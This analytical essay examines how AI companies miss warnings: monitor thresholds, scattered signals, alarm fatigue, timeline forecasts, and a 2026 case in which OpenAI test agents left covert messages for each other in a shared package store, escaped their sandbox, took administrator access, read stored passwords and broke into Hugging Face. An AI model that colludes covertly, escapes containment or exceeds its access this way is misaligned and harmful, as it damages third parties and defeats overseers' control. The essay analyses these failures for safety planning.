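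The right setting depends on how much harm a missed run could do. Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one catches three more dangerous runs but adds 900 false alarms, or 300 for each extra catch. The company should therefore choose the sensitive setting if missing a dangerous run is more than 300 times as bad as checking a harmless one. That is easily true if a missed run could break into another company's computers, and probably false if the worst outcome is a broken test file. OpenAI's failure to act on alerts in June and July 2026 shows that frontier AI companies face this problem in practice.

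Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the company needs a better monitor or a second check. If a second monitor with the same error rates examined the 1,009 alerts from the sensitive setting, it would pass on about 8 real ones and only 10 false ones. But this works only if the two monitors' errors are independent, and two copies of the same AI model would probably misjudge many of the same runs.

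The company also can't calculate these rates from its own records, because reviewers discover false alarms when they check them, but nobody sees the dangerous runs that the monitor missed. Engineers can estimate the hit rate by secretly inserting runs they have deliberately made dangerous, although real dangers may look different from staged ones.

Some leaders avoid the choice by waiting until a warning is beyond doubt. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to argue that military planners who count on such a warning gain a false sense of security. In the example's terms, they have set the threshold so high that they get almost no false alarms but also very few hits. They also lose time, because the evidence may not be conclusive until the attack has begun.

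### When nobody sees all the signals

In the example, one monitor sees everything relevant about each run. In large organisations, several groups usually each see only part of the evidence.

Wohlstetter found that no person or agency had all the signals about Japan at any one time. Only a few senior people saw the decoded diplomatic messages, too briefly to study them, and each assumed that the others would interpret them the same way. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, did not receive them. The New York Review of Books defends withholding them from him, because they would not have helped him and wider circulation might have revealed that the United States had broken the code. But it criticises Washington for not telling him that Japan had divided Pearl Harbor into five areas to report more precisely on American warships.

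In the earlier calculation about a model that may be hiding its mistakes, three independent signals, each five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, raised the probability of danger from 1% to about 56%. If three teams at the company each see only one of the signals, each team will correctly put the probability at about 5%. The company can lose most of the warning this way even though nobody explains anything away.

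If 100 out of 10,000 models are hiding mistakes, and three unrelated signals each appear in half of those models and a tenth of the honest ones, then any one signal will appear in 50 dishonest models and 990 honest ones. A single signal is therefore usually a false alarm. All three will appear together in about 12 dishonest models and 10 honest ones, because honest models often produce one odd result but rarely three unrelated ones.

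If the company investigates only when someone's estimate passes 10%, none of the three teams will ask for an investigation, and none will have made a mistake. Even a manager who receives all three reports of 5% is likely to average them and conclude that the risk is 5%. To estimate the risk correctly, the manager needs to know what each team saw, or at least that each started from 1% and saw different evidence.

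Independence is a hard condition to meet. Blum and Paté-Cornell, in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an analyst who must decide whether to warn a leader now or wait for more information, and they treat independent and correlated signals separately. If all three signals came from one faulty log, as in the earlier example, pooling them would create a false alarm. Pooling also gives the central team every other team's noise. So a company that wants to combine its evidence has to record where each signal came from and give someone enough time to compare the signals.

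### How warnings lose their force

False alarms can make people respond less to later warnings. This is often called alarm fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect, and it is partly reasonable. Wohlstetter thought that the earlier alerts of 1941 had dulled the response to later signs of danger.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a new monitor is useful, meaning one in ten of its alerts points to a real danger, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, meaning none do. If twenty alerts in a row are false, the manager should lower the chance that the monitor is useful to about 11%, because a useful monitor would produce such a run only 12% of the time.

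Successful prevention can have the same effect with much less justification. Suppose instead that engineers stop every flagged run before it can do harm. A useful monitor would on average have found two real dangers in those twenty alerts, but none of the twenty runs would cause harm. A manager who counts every harmless outcome as a false alarm will again arrive at 11%. This is a mistake, because a stopped run causes no harm whether or not it was dangerous. Scholars call this general problem the "paradox of warning".

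Levite reports that Israel's intelligence services warned of a possible Hamas attack in April 2023, and that Hamas then called it off, apparently because it realised that Israel had discovered its plans. Levite raises the possibility that this warning, which may have been correct, made the next one less believable before Hamas attacked that October.

Engineers at an AI company can take a run that was stopped after an alert and replay it in a sandbox to see what the agent would have done. If they record the result, their manager can judge the monitor by how many of its alerts were real. But replaying runs takes time, and a company with a thousand alerts a week may not investigate many of them.

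The volume of alerts is a problem even when everyone understands the statistics. At the sensitive setting in the earlier example, someone who reviews the first hundred alerts has about a 40% chance of seeing no real ones. People who rarely find anything tend to look less carefully. If tired reviewers dismissed a third of the real alerts, the company would catch six dangerous runs instead of nine. At the strict setting, attentive reviewers would also catch six, and they would have about a tenth as many alerts to read.

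### A test on declassified cables

The claim that warning signs always precede a failure, which Wirtz has called the "First Law of Intelligence Failure", rests mainly on investigations of disasters. Investigators who know the outcome can search the files for whatever pointed to it. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tried to avoid this by using software that searched the files without any information about what happened next.

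The researchers used declassified cables between the US State Department and its posts abroad, dating from 1973 up to two surprises of 1979: the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the revolution that overthrew the Shah of Iran. After removing duplicates and damaged texts, they had about 14,200 cables on Afghanistan and 31,300 on Iran. They compared the approach to each crisis with the quiet years up to the mid-1970s, which they treated as a success because analysts had rightly raised no alarm.

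A language model converted each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that cables with similar meanings have similar numbers. The researchers then ran two searches:

- To find possible signals in the noise, they looked within overlapping 90-day periods for outliers, meaning cables that did not belong to any group of similar ones. They repeated the search with nine combinations of settings and kept the cables that appeared as outliers in at least three.
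- To find patterns across many cables, they calculated the average meaning and the spread of meanings for each 30-day period, and looked for points at which either changed abruptly.

The outliers appeared throughout both sets of cables rather than clustering before the crises, and were slightly more common in the first half of the period. Some Afghan outliers from 1974 and 1975 described the government's instability and growing Soviet influence over its army, but the government did not fall until 1978. One of the strongest Afghan outliers was about the trade in dried apricots. Some Iranian outliers reported student protests in 1973 and 1976 that came to nothing. Another from 1978, about reports that Ayatollah Khomeini was getting weapons from Libya, looks much more significant now.

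The search for broader changes showed that abrupt changes became more frequent as the crises approached, especially in Afghanistan. In Iran, noticeable shifts began in late 1977, as reporting focused more on a few political issues. But the changes were not exceptionally large compared with earlier ones, so an analyst would not have seen a sudden break that signaled the coming crisis.

Kern and colleagues interpret their results cautiously, but not entirely consistently. They say that the number of outliers differed between quiet and failed periods, but also that the ratio of signal to noise was roughly constant. They had proposed that equal numbers in both periods would support the First Law. That is debatable, because if strange cables are just as common in quiet years, finding one doesn't help an analyst predict trouble. Either way, they found no surge of unusual cables before the surprises.

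Unusualness is also a poor measure of whether a cable contains a warning. If twenty diplomats report the same danger in similar words, their cables form a group, and the software may stop counting them as outliers just when the evidence is strongest. The second search should partly make up for this, and it did find more changes near the end. The researchers had only diplomatic cables, while intelligence analysts also used military and secret reports. They ran no formal statistical test, because they could not say exactly when success ended and failure began.

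A count of strange cables also cannot show how seriously their writers took the danger. In an earlier study, *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021) combined close reading of documents with computer analysis of the Iranian cables. They found that American officials in Iran reported the protests but were slow to stress how serious they were. The ambassador did not send "Thinking the Unthinkable", a recognisable warning that the Shah might fall, until 9 November 1978, about two months before the Shah left the country.

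Two cases from one decade suggest that the First Law is less informative than it sounds, though they cannot disprove it. Similar messages also turn up in years when nothing happens. So if investigators of an accident at an AI company find five worried messages from the month before, they should also count the equally worried messages from ordinary months. If ordinary months usually have five too, the messages could not have predicted when the accident would happen, but they might still have described a danger that the company could have confirmed by running a test.

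Kern and colleagues suggest avoiding hindsight altogether by having one group of analysts secretly label signals before anyone knows the outcome, while a control group judges the same material without labels. They are unsure whether this is practical for intelligence agencies. An AI company could try it with little effort by asking reviewers to record which alerts they consider serious, sealing the answers and comparing them six months later with what the agents had actually done.

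## Assumptions about the pace of AI progress

A company's beliefs about how fast AI will improve determine when it expects to need each safeguard. If engineers think a model able to escape from a sandbox is three years away, they can reasonably wait a year before starting on a stronger sandbox. If that model arrives in eighteen months, they will probably finish the new sandbox too late, even if they keep to their schedule.

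Frontier AI companies have written a good deal about how fast they expect AI to progress, in safety plans, essays and forecasts. These sources show only what the companies were willing to say publicly, but enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts against events.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest written example. It describes how Google DeepMind could prevent AI from doing severe harm to humanity. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper lists five assumptions and explains how the plan depends on each.

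| Assumption | What the plan does because of it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues: developers keep improving AI through learning and search, using more computing power, more data and better algorithms | Concentrates on safeguards that fit today's training methods | If progress stalls, the danger shrinks as well. If a different method takes over, much of the plan no longer applies |
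| There is no human ceiling: AI will not stop improving when it matches the best humans | Uses AI to help people supervise AI | Some of that work is unnecessary, though huge numbers of human-level systems would still be hard to supervise |
| Timelines are uncertain: AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, or much later | Favours safeguards that engineers can install at short notice | If AGI is reliably decades away, the plan neglects slower research that might have made AI safer |
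| Progress may accelerate as AI takes over AI research | Hands more and more safety research to AI | If no acceleration comes, staff have more time than they expected |
| Progress is approximately continuous: steady increases in computing power, data and research effort do not produce sudden, large jumps in general ability | Tests each generation of models and prepares for the next few | A sudden, broad jump creates dangers that nobody has prepared for |

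Shah and colleagues discuss failure in the most detail for the first assumption. Several other entries in the last column are inferences from how the plan works.

Their evidence for the first assumption is mostly the record of scaling. The computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. About every eight months, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. An analysis they cite found that by 2030 a company could feasibly train a model with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

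One argument that AI need not stop at human level is that it already beats everyone at some tasks. The best chess program in 2024 had a rating of 3,643, against a human record of 2,882, which implies that it would score about 98.8% of the available points against the highest-rated player in history. A search for a principled reason why AI should stop at human level also found none, but this is weaker evidence because the search might have missed one.

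The third assumption is based on people's poor record of forecasting AI. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. An earlier review of 95 predictions found that experts' forecasts contradicted each other and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

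The case for acceleration comes partly from a model of economic growth. Applied to AI, the model gives the growth rate of software efficiency, *A*, as θ × *I*^λ ÷ *A*^β, where *I* is the amount of research effort, θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software gets more research out of the same machines, so *I* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each improvement then makes the next one come faster if λ is greater than β, while progress slows down if λ is smaller.

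Economists have estimated the ratio of λ to β from the history of software, and a ratio above 1 would mean acceleration. The best data, from computer chess, give 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The typical estimate in four other fields is above 1, but these estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. The model leaves out the need for expensive experiments, which would slow progress, and the growing supply of chips, which would speed it up. Shah and colleagues conclude only that acceleration is plausible enough to plan for.

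As evidence that progress is continuous, Shah and colleagues cite studies in which researchers predicted average scores across many tests fairly well from the computing power used in training. Individual abilities do sometimes appear suddenly, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. In two of them, developers had increased computing power about tenfold. They accept some surprises, provided that these are rare, moderate in size and confined to narrow skills. They also mention the risk, outside a company's control, that users might discover a technique that suddenly makes a released model more capable after it has passed its safety tests.

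These assumptions are unusually candid for a company to publish, and the range of dates makes the plan broader than a typical official future. Shah and colleagues also say that a new paradigm would force them to start again.

### Smooth progress can still be too fast

The continuity assumption is less reassuring than it seems, because ability can rise smoothly with computing power, data and research effort and still rise quickly over time. Suppose that a tenfold increase in research effort reliably produces a moderate gain in ability. Human researchers might need two years to supply that effort, while AI researchers might need two months. Progress is equally continuous in both cases, but engineers who need six months to build a better sandbox will finish before the gain arrives only if humans do the research.

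Shah and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose using AI to speed up safety research too. They expect AI to accelerate safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates for the foreseeable future, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. Their plan depends heavily on this expectation, but it is not among their five listed assumptions.

Evidence from November 2026 gives some reason to doubt this assumption. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical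 arguments. Models have improved most at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

If AI speeds up coding much more than it speeds up designing evaluations, a central part of safety research, each new model will arrive sooner while its tests take nearly as long to write as before. But capabilities research also needs judgement, such as choosing which idea to pursue, so AI may not speed it up as much as it speeds up coding.

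AI progress already seems to have accelerated at one company. METR investigated Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

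Anthropic's written threshold for this situation is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's figures that it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

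Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the measure used. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A planner who used the eightfold figure would expect much more progress in a year than one who used METR's twofold estimate. Even a doubling of the pace would cut the time to spare for a safeguard from eighteen months to nine.

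In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. This finding is about the quality of Anthropic's argument, so the conclusion could still have been correct.

### OpenAI's plan to automate research

Google DeepMind's researchers treat automated AI research as a possibility to prepare for, while OpenAI has made it a goal. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said it might completely fail to meet these goals.

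A goal differs from a forecast because a company can move people and computers to meet it. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks the company could make its models better at mathematics research in particular if it concentrated on that (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). It has not prioritized this because it feels more urgency about recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly develops its own successors, and about automating research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend.

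Pachocki published the essay in September 2026, the same month as the intern target. The essay lists an automated researcher as a top priority but gives no date for it. Citing internal results, Pachocki strongly expects that progress could continue at its recent speed into recursive self-improvement, and that the next few years will probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the last few.

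In the essay, Pachocki is much less confident that people will understand what they have built. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. To understand its models, OpenAI has relied mainly on reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while working on a problem. This is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. AI progress shortens the time available for a warning, and it may also make the warning harder to obtain.

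Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If OpenAI is later caught without adequate monitoring, the company will have failed to act on a danger that someone there recognised, and its leaders will have trouble arguing otherwise. But one senior scientist's essay does not show what the rest of the company believes, or which of the company's views affect its schedule.

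### Leaders who disagree about dates

The heads of the leading companies have different forecasts. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave about a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He expected the natural sciences to be harder to automate than coding or mathematics because scientists often have to run experiments to check their answers.

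Amodei and Hassabis were forecasting different things, so their dates are not directly comparable. But a safety team that followed Amodei's forecast would have had perhaps a year to prepare for a major change in how companies write software. A team that followed Hassabis's would have planned for a reasonable chance that the hardest problems were still five years or more away.

This disagreement is good evidence against a single industry view of timelines, but much weaker evidence against a shared official future, because people can agree about what will happen while disagreeing about when. Both companies are scaling up the same general kind of model and expect it to eventually surpass people, so an event that overturned those beliefs would surprise them equally.

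### How the forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to eighteen months.

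| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
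| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Date when AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did and still badly underestimated it on the two tests. In August 2025 Todd did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. According to Todd, though, events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of that scenario's pace.

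Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent increase in the pace would last, so Todd often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, though it looks tiny, and the same rate of progress would take a score from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters underestimated the pace of change in some areas but not in others. Most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point. Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

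### Were people inside the companies less blind?

Todd's results count against the simplest version of the worry about insiders, which is that shared assumptions blinded company leaders to the pace of progress. If they had, outsiders should have forecast it better, but they did worse. This is consistent with leaders having benefited from seeing unreleased models and unpublished results. Expertise alone does not explain the difference very well, because superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on short-run questions in a 2022 forecasting tournament described in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and neither group beat simple algorithms.

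But leaders may also have been right for reasons other than better information. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will score well when progress is rapid. Company leaders also help to cause what they predict, since they decide how much to spend on the next model. And eighteen months is a short period, and most of the questions depended on the same trend, so a forecaster who got the trend right would have got many answers right at once.

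One way to separate these explanations is to look at questions on which enthusiasm and inside knowledge would lead to different predictions. Before a model is finished, its developers could privately predict its results on twenty tests, including some they expect to be disappointing, and record those predictions. If they correctly predict the disappointments too, they have real knowledge. No company has published such a record for its senior leaders.

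A company could forecast AI abilities very well and still be unprepared. Todd scored forecasts of test results, revenue and economic effects. Nobody has scored company leaders in the same way on their predictions of when their monitoring would stop working or whether a sandbox would contain a model. Inside knowledge also has limits, because staff have reportedly been shocked by their own company's unreleased models.

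A company may also plan for slower progress than its leaders publicly predict. For example, its chief executive might forecast a major change within a year while its security team works to a three-year plan. It would be useful to check whether the deadlines for safeguards change when the forecast does.

### Planning for the wrong doubling time

Suppose a company's plan assumes that AI ability doubles every seven months, but it actually doubles every four.

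| Months from now | Growth in the plan | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 14 | 4 times | 11 times |
| 18 | 6 times | 23 times |
| 24 | 11 times | 64 times |

The company plans for roughly 11-fold growth in two years but gets 64-fold growth. It reaches the level it expected at 24 months after about 14 months.

Now suppose that engineers start an eighteen-month project to build safeguards for models at that level. They expect to finish six months before those models arrive. Although nobody on the project works slowly or ignores a warning, they finish about four months after the models arrive, and by then the newest models are twice as capable as the ones they designed the safeguards for.

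These two doubling times are realistic. The usual measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, often 50%, where length is the time a human expert would take. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about seven months (210 days) historically, six months (185 days) in 2024 and four and a half months (135 days) in 2025. Newsroom America gives METR's figure as four months and reports that METR found in its November 2026 update that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

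A 64-fold longer time horizon does not make a model 64 times as capable or as dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear right answers, and that models do worse on messier work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company still needs to work out which dangerous abilities appear at which time horizon.

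A company may also take a while to notice that its plan is wrong. In the example, actual ability is only 1.6 times the planned level after six months and 2.4 times after a year, and individual measurements have much wider margins of error than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

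The trend across many models is easier to establish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that inflates every model's score by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Planners should therefore give more weight to results from several successive models than to one startling result, and should be readier to revise the schedule when those results depart from it.

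Even people who watch these figures closely can underestimate the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, having already raised the estimate to allow for a faster trend. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

### Hurrying for progress that does not come

The opposite mistake is to rush because of an expected advance that doesn't arrive. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, with models reaching a time horizon of about eight hours by August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, so the forecast was wrong mainly about timing.

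A company that had reorganised around the August date could still have harmed itself. In the earlier example, suppose the plan assumes a doubling every four months, but the actual doubling time is seven months. Managers expect dangerous models in 14 months, so they cancel the 18-month project and choose a weaker safeguard that takes a year. The models arrive after 24 months, six months after the better safeguard would have been ready.

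Moving fast can seem especially reasonable when the goal is protection. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems, but warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument depends on dangerous systems arriving soon. If they are further away than a company thinks, it will have accepted weaker testing to get defences sooner, when it had time to build them more carefully.

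If safeguards arrive late, people outside the company may be harmed, and some of that harm may be irreversible, whereas early safeguards mostly waste the company's money, unless it gave up something better to get them. This difference favours preparing for the faster pace, but it does not justify abandoning slower research. In the example, the company could pay for both projects, building the one-year safeguard while continuing the eighteen-month one. It could also agree in advance which measurements would lead it to change the schedule.

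Google DeepMind's plan hedges only partly in this way. Shah and colleagues concentrate on safeguards that engineers can install quickly, and leave out foundational research that could take many years but might make AI safer. That is sensible if someone else is doing the slower research, but if every company reasons the same way, nobody will have done it, even if there turns out to have been time for it.

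## Assumptions about threats, and the warnings OpenAI missed in 2026

Engineers use a threat model to choose what to monitor and which alerts to treat as urgent. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what route, and with what abilities. If it leaves out a danger, engineers can finish every planned safeguard and still be unprepared for that danger. They probably won't monitor for it either, so they will see little evidence that anything is missing.

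In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed some of the same behaviour more than six weeks earlier. OpenAI has published an unusual amount about the case, but California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI has withheld much more.

### What the frameworks track

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control.

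The companies sort dangers mainly by what a single model can do. This works for biological threats, where the main worry is a user who asks a model for help with a weapon. It works less well for dangers that depend on how many copies of a model are running and what they share. OpenAI had considered misbehaving models, and its framework lists undermining safeguards and unauthorised self-replication as research topics. But its three tracked categories do not include agents that begin cooperating during a test without being asked to.

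Under the framework, a model with "High" ability needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while only a model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. OpenAI has to test a model to find out which level it has reached, and it tests hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off so that the result reflects everything the model can do. Containment then depends mostly on the sandbox. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. If so, OpenAI needed the stronger safeguards before it ran the test that would have shown they were required.

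OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists three risks that the sandbox's network controls addressed: unauthorised outbound traffic, contact with prohibited sites, and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. The list doesn't include communication between agents, although most of the agents were supposed to work alone. They all had access to Artifactory, a shared internal store of software packages, and many used the same login details for it.

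A simple calculation shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose a break-in requires four discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a 1 in 100 million chance of making all four. Even with 10,000 isolated agents, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.01%. If the agents share what they find, about 100 will make each discovery, and the group will almost certainly have all four. Real discoveries are not independent, since an agent that is good at one is probably good at the others, so sharing makes less difference than this calculation suggests. But engineers who assessed the sandbox against lone agents could still have badly overestimated its strength.

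### The signals of May and June

An agent left the first note on 12 May, during a training run. It needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it wrote in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI does not describe anyone noticing this at the time. A stray file in a shared store looks like clutter, and no monitor was set up to detect messages. OpenAI had the evidence on its own machines but had failed to gather it.

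By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was, what its members concluded or whom they told. They could reasonably have interpreted this as ordinary reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers have known about reward hacking for at least a decade, and they usually fix each instance as it comes up. The more alarming interpretation was that two barriers had failed, one between the agents and the internet and one between the agents themselves.

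OpenAI had gathered the evidence by this point. The team may have mistaken the danger for a routine bug, or it may have sent a warning that nobody acted on, in which case the failure came later, in communication or action. The published accounts fit both possibilities.

Because of the delay, staff also missed a chance in late May to correct behaviour that some of the models were still learning in training. The agents that led the July attack had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. It believes that training reinforced the behaviour.

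The most puzzling decision came on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, did not need to stop. Agents in the run had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. A security tool had flagged unusual scanning of the internal network, and responders had traced it to the run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a way into the network.

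Here too, the responders could have found an innocent explanation. Models in ExploitGym are supposed to hack, so a responder might expect an ExploitGym agent to behave like a hacker, just as Israeli officers expected an Egyptian army on exercise to move troops. The activity they had traced was also inside OpenAI's own research environment. But the agents were supposed to attack an assigned target, and the package store was not that target. If the responders missed that distinction, they failed to recognise the danger, but if they saw it and let the run continue, they failed to act.

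The 27 June alert is also easy to miss in OpenAI's own accounts. The technical report describes it in the main text but not in the table of key events at the end. The timeline in the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does not include it either.

### A security fault, repaired

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and it stopped working. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account, scripts that could run commands, and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' login details, blocked the flaw they knew about and told the software's maker. By 6 July they had a rebuilt version running.

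This was a competent response to a security fault. But according to OpenAI, the leaders directing it did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, so either that finding never reached the leaders or they did not understand it. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, which may have made the problem look solved.

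The leaders recognised a smaller danger than the one they faced. A patch fixes a software flaw, but it doesn't stop thousands of agents from searching for another whenever they get stuck.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI then launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. By just after midnight UTC on 8 July, one had reached an outside website. Later that day, after the repair had held for about a day of testing, agents found a new way to leave each other messages.

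### The intrusion and the search for its source

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not know. It already used software to monitor models' chains of thought during most internal coding work and many large training runs, but not during these evaluations. Not using it there is the clearest failure to gather evidence in the case. One agent had written that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

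OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI used hindsight during the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved, and a monitor usually does well on the case its designers studied.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted it as a customer and asked, as most companies would have, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had used Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had left exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but a security team that knew about it and about the hacking tests then under way would have had good reason to ask whether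 OpenAI was the source. The company had this evidence when it contacted Hugging Face but did not recognise what it meant.

On 19 July staff received another alert, about odd requests linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took control of one of the machines their sandbox ran on. This time staff recognised the danger but acted too slowly to prevent further damage.

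On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, which had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection only when they compared what they had. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

### What the agents were trying to do

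When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident, it said that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The announcement did not mention the message board or the signals of May and June, perhaps because the investigation was only a day or two old and the people who wrote the announcement still knew little. The announcement also made the incident look like a familiar problem, a model cheating on a test, though on a much larger scale.

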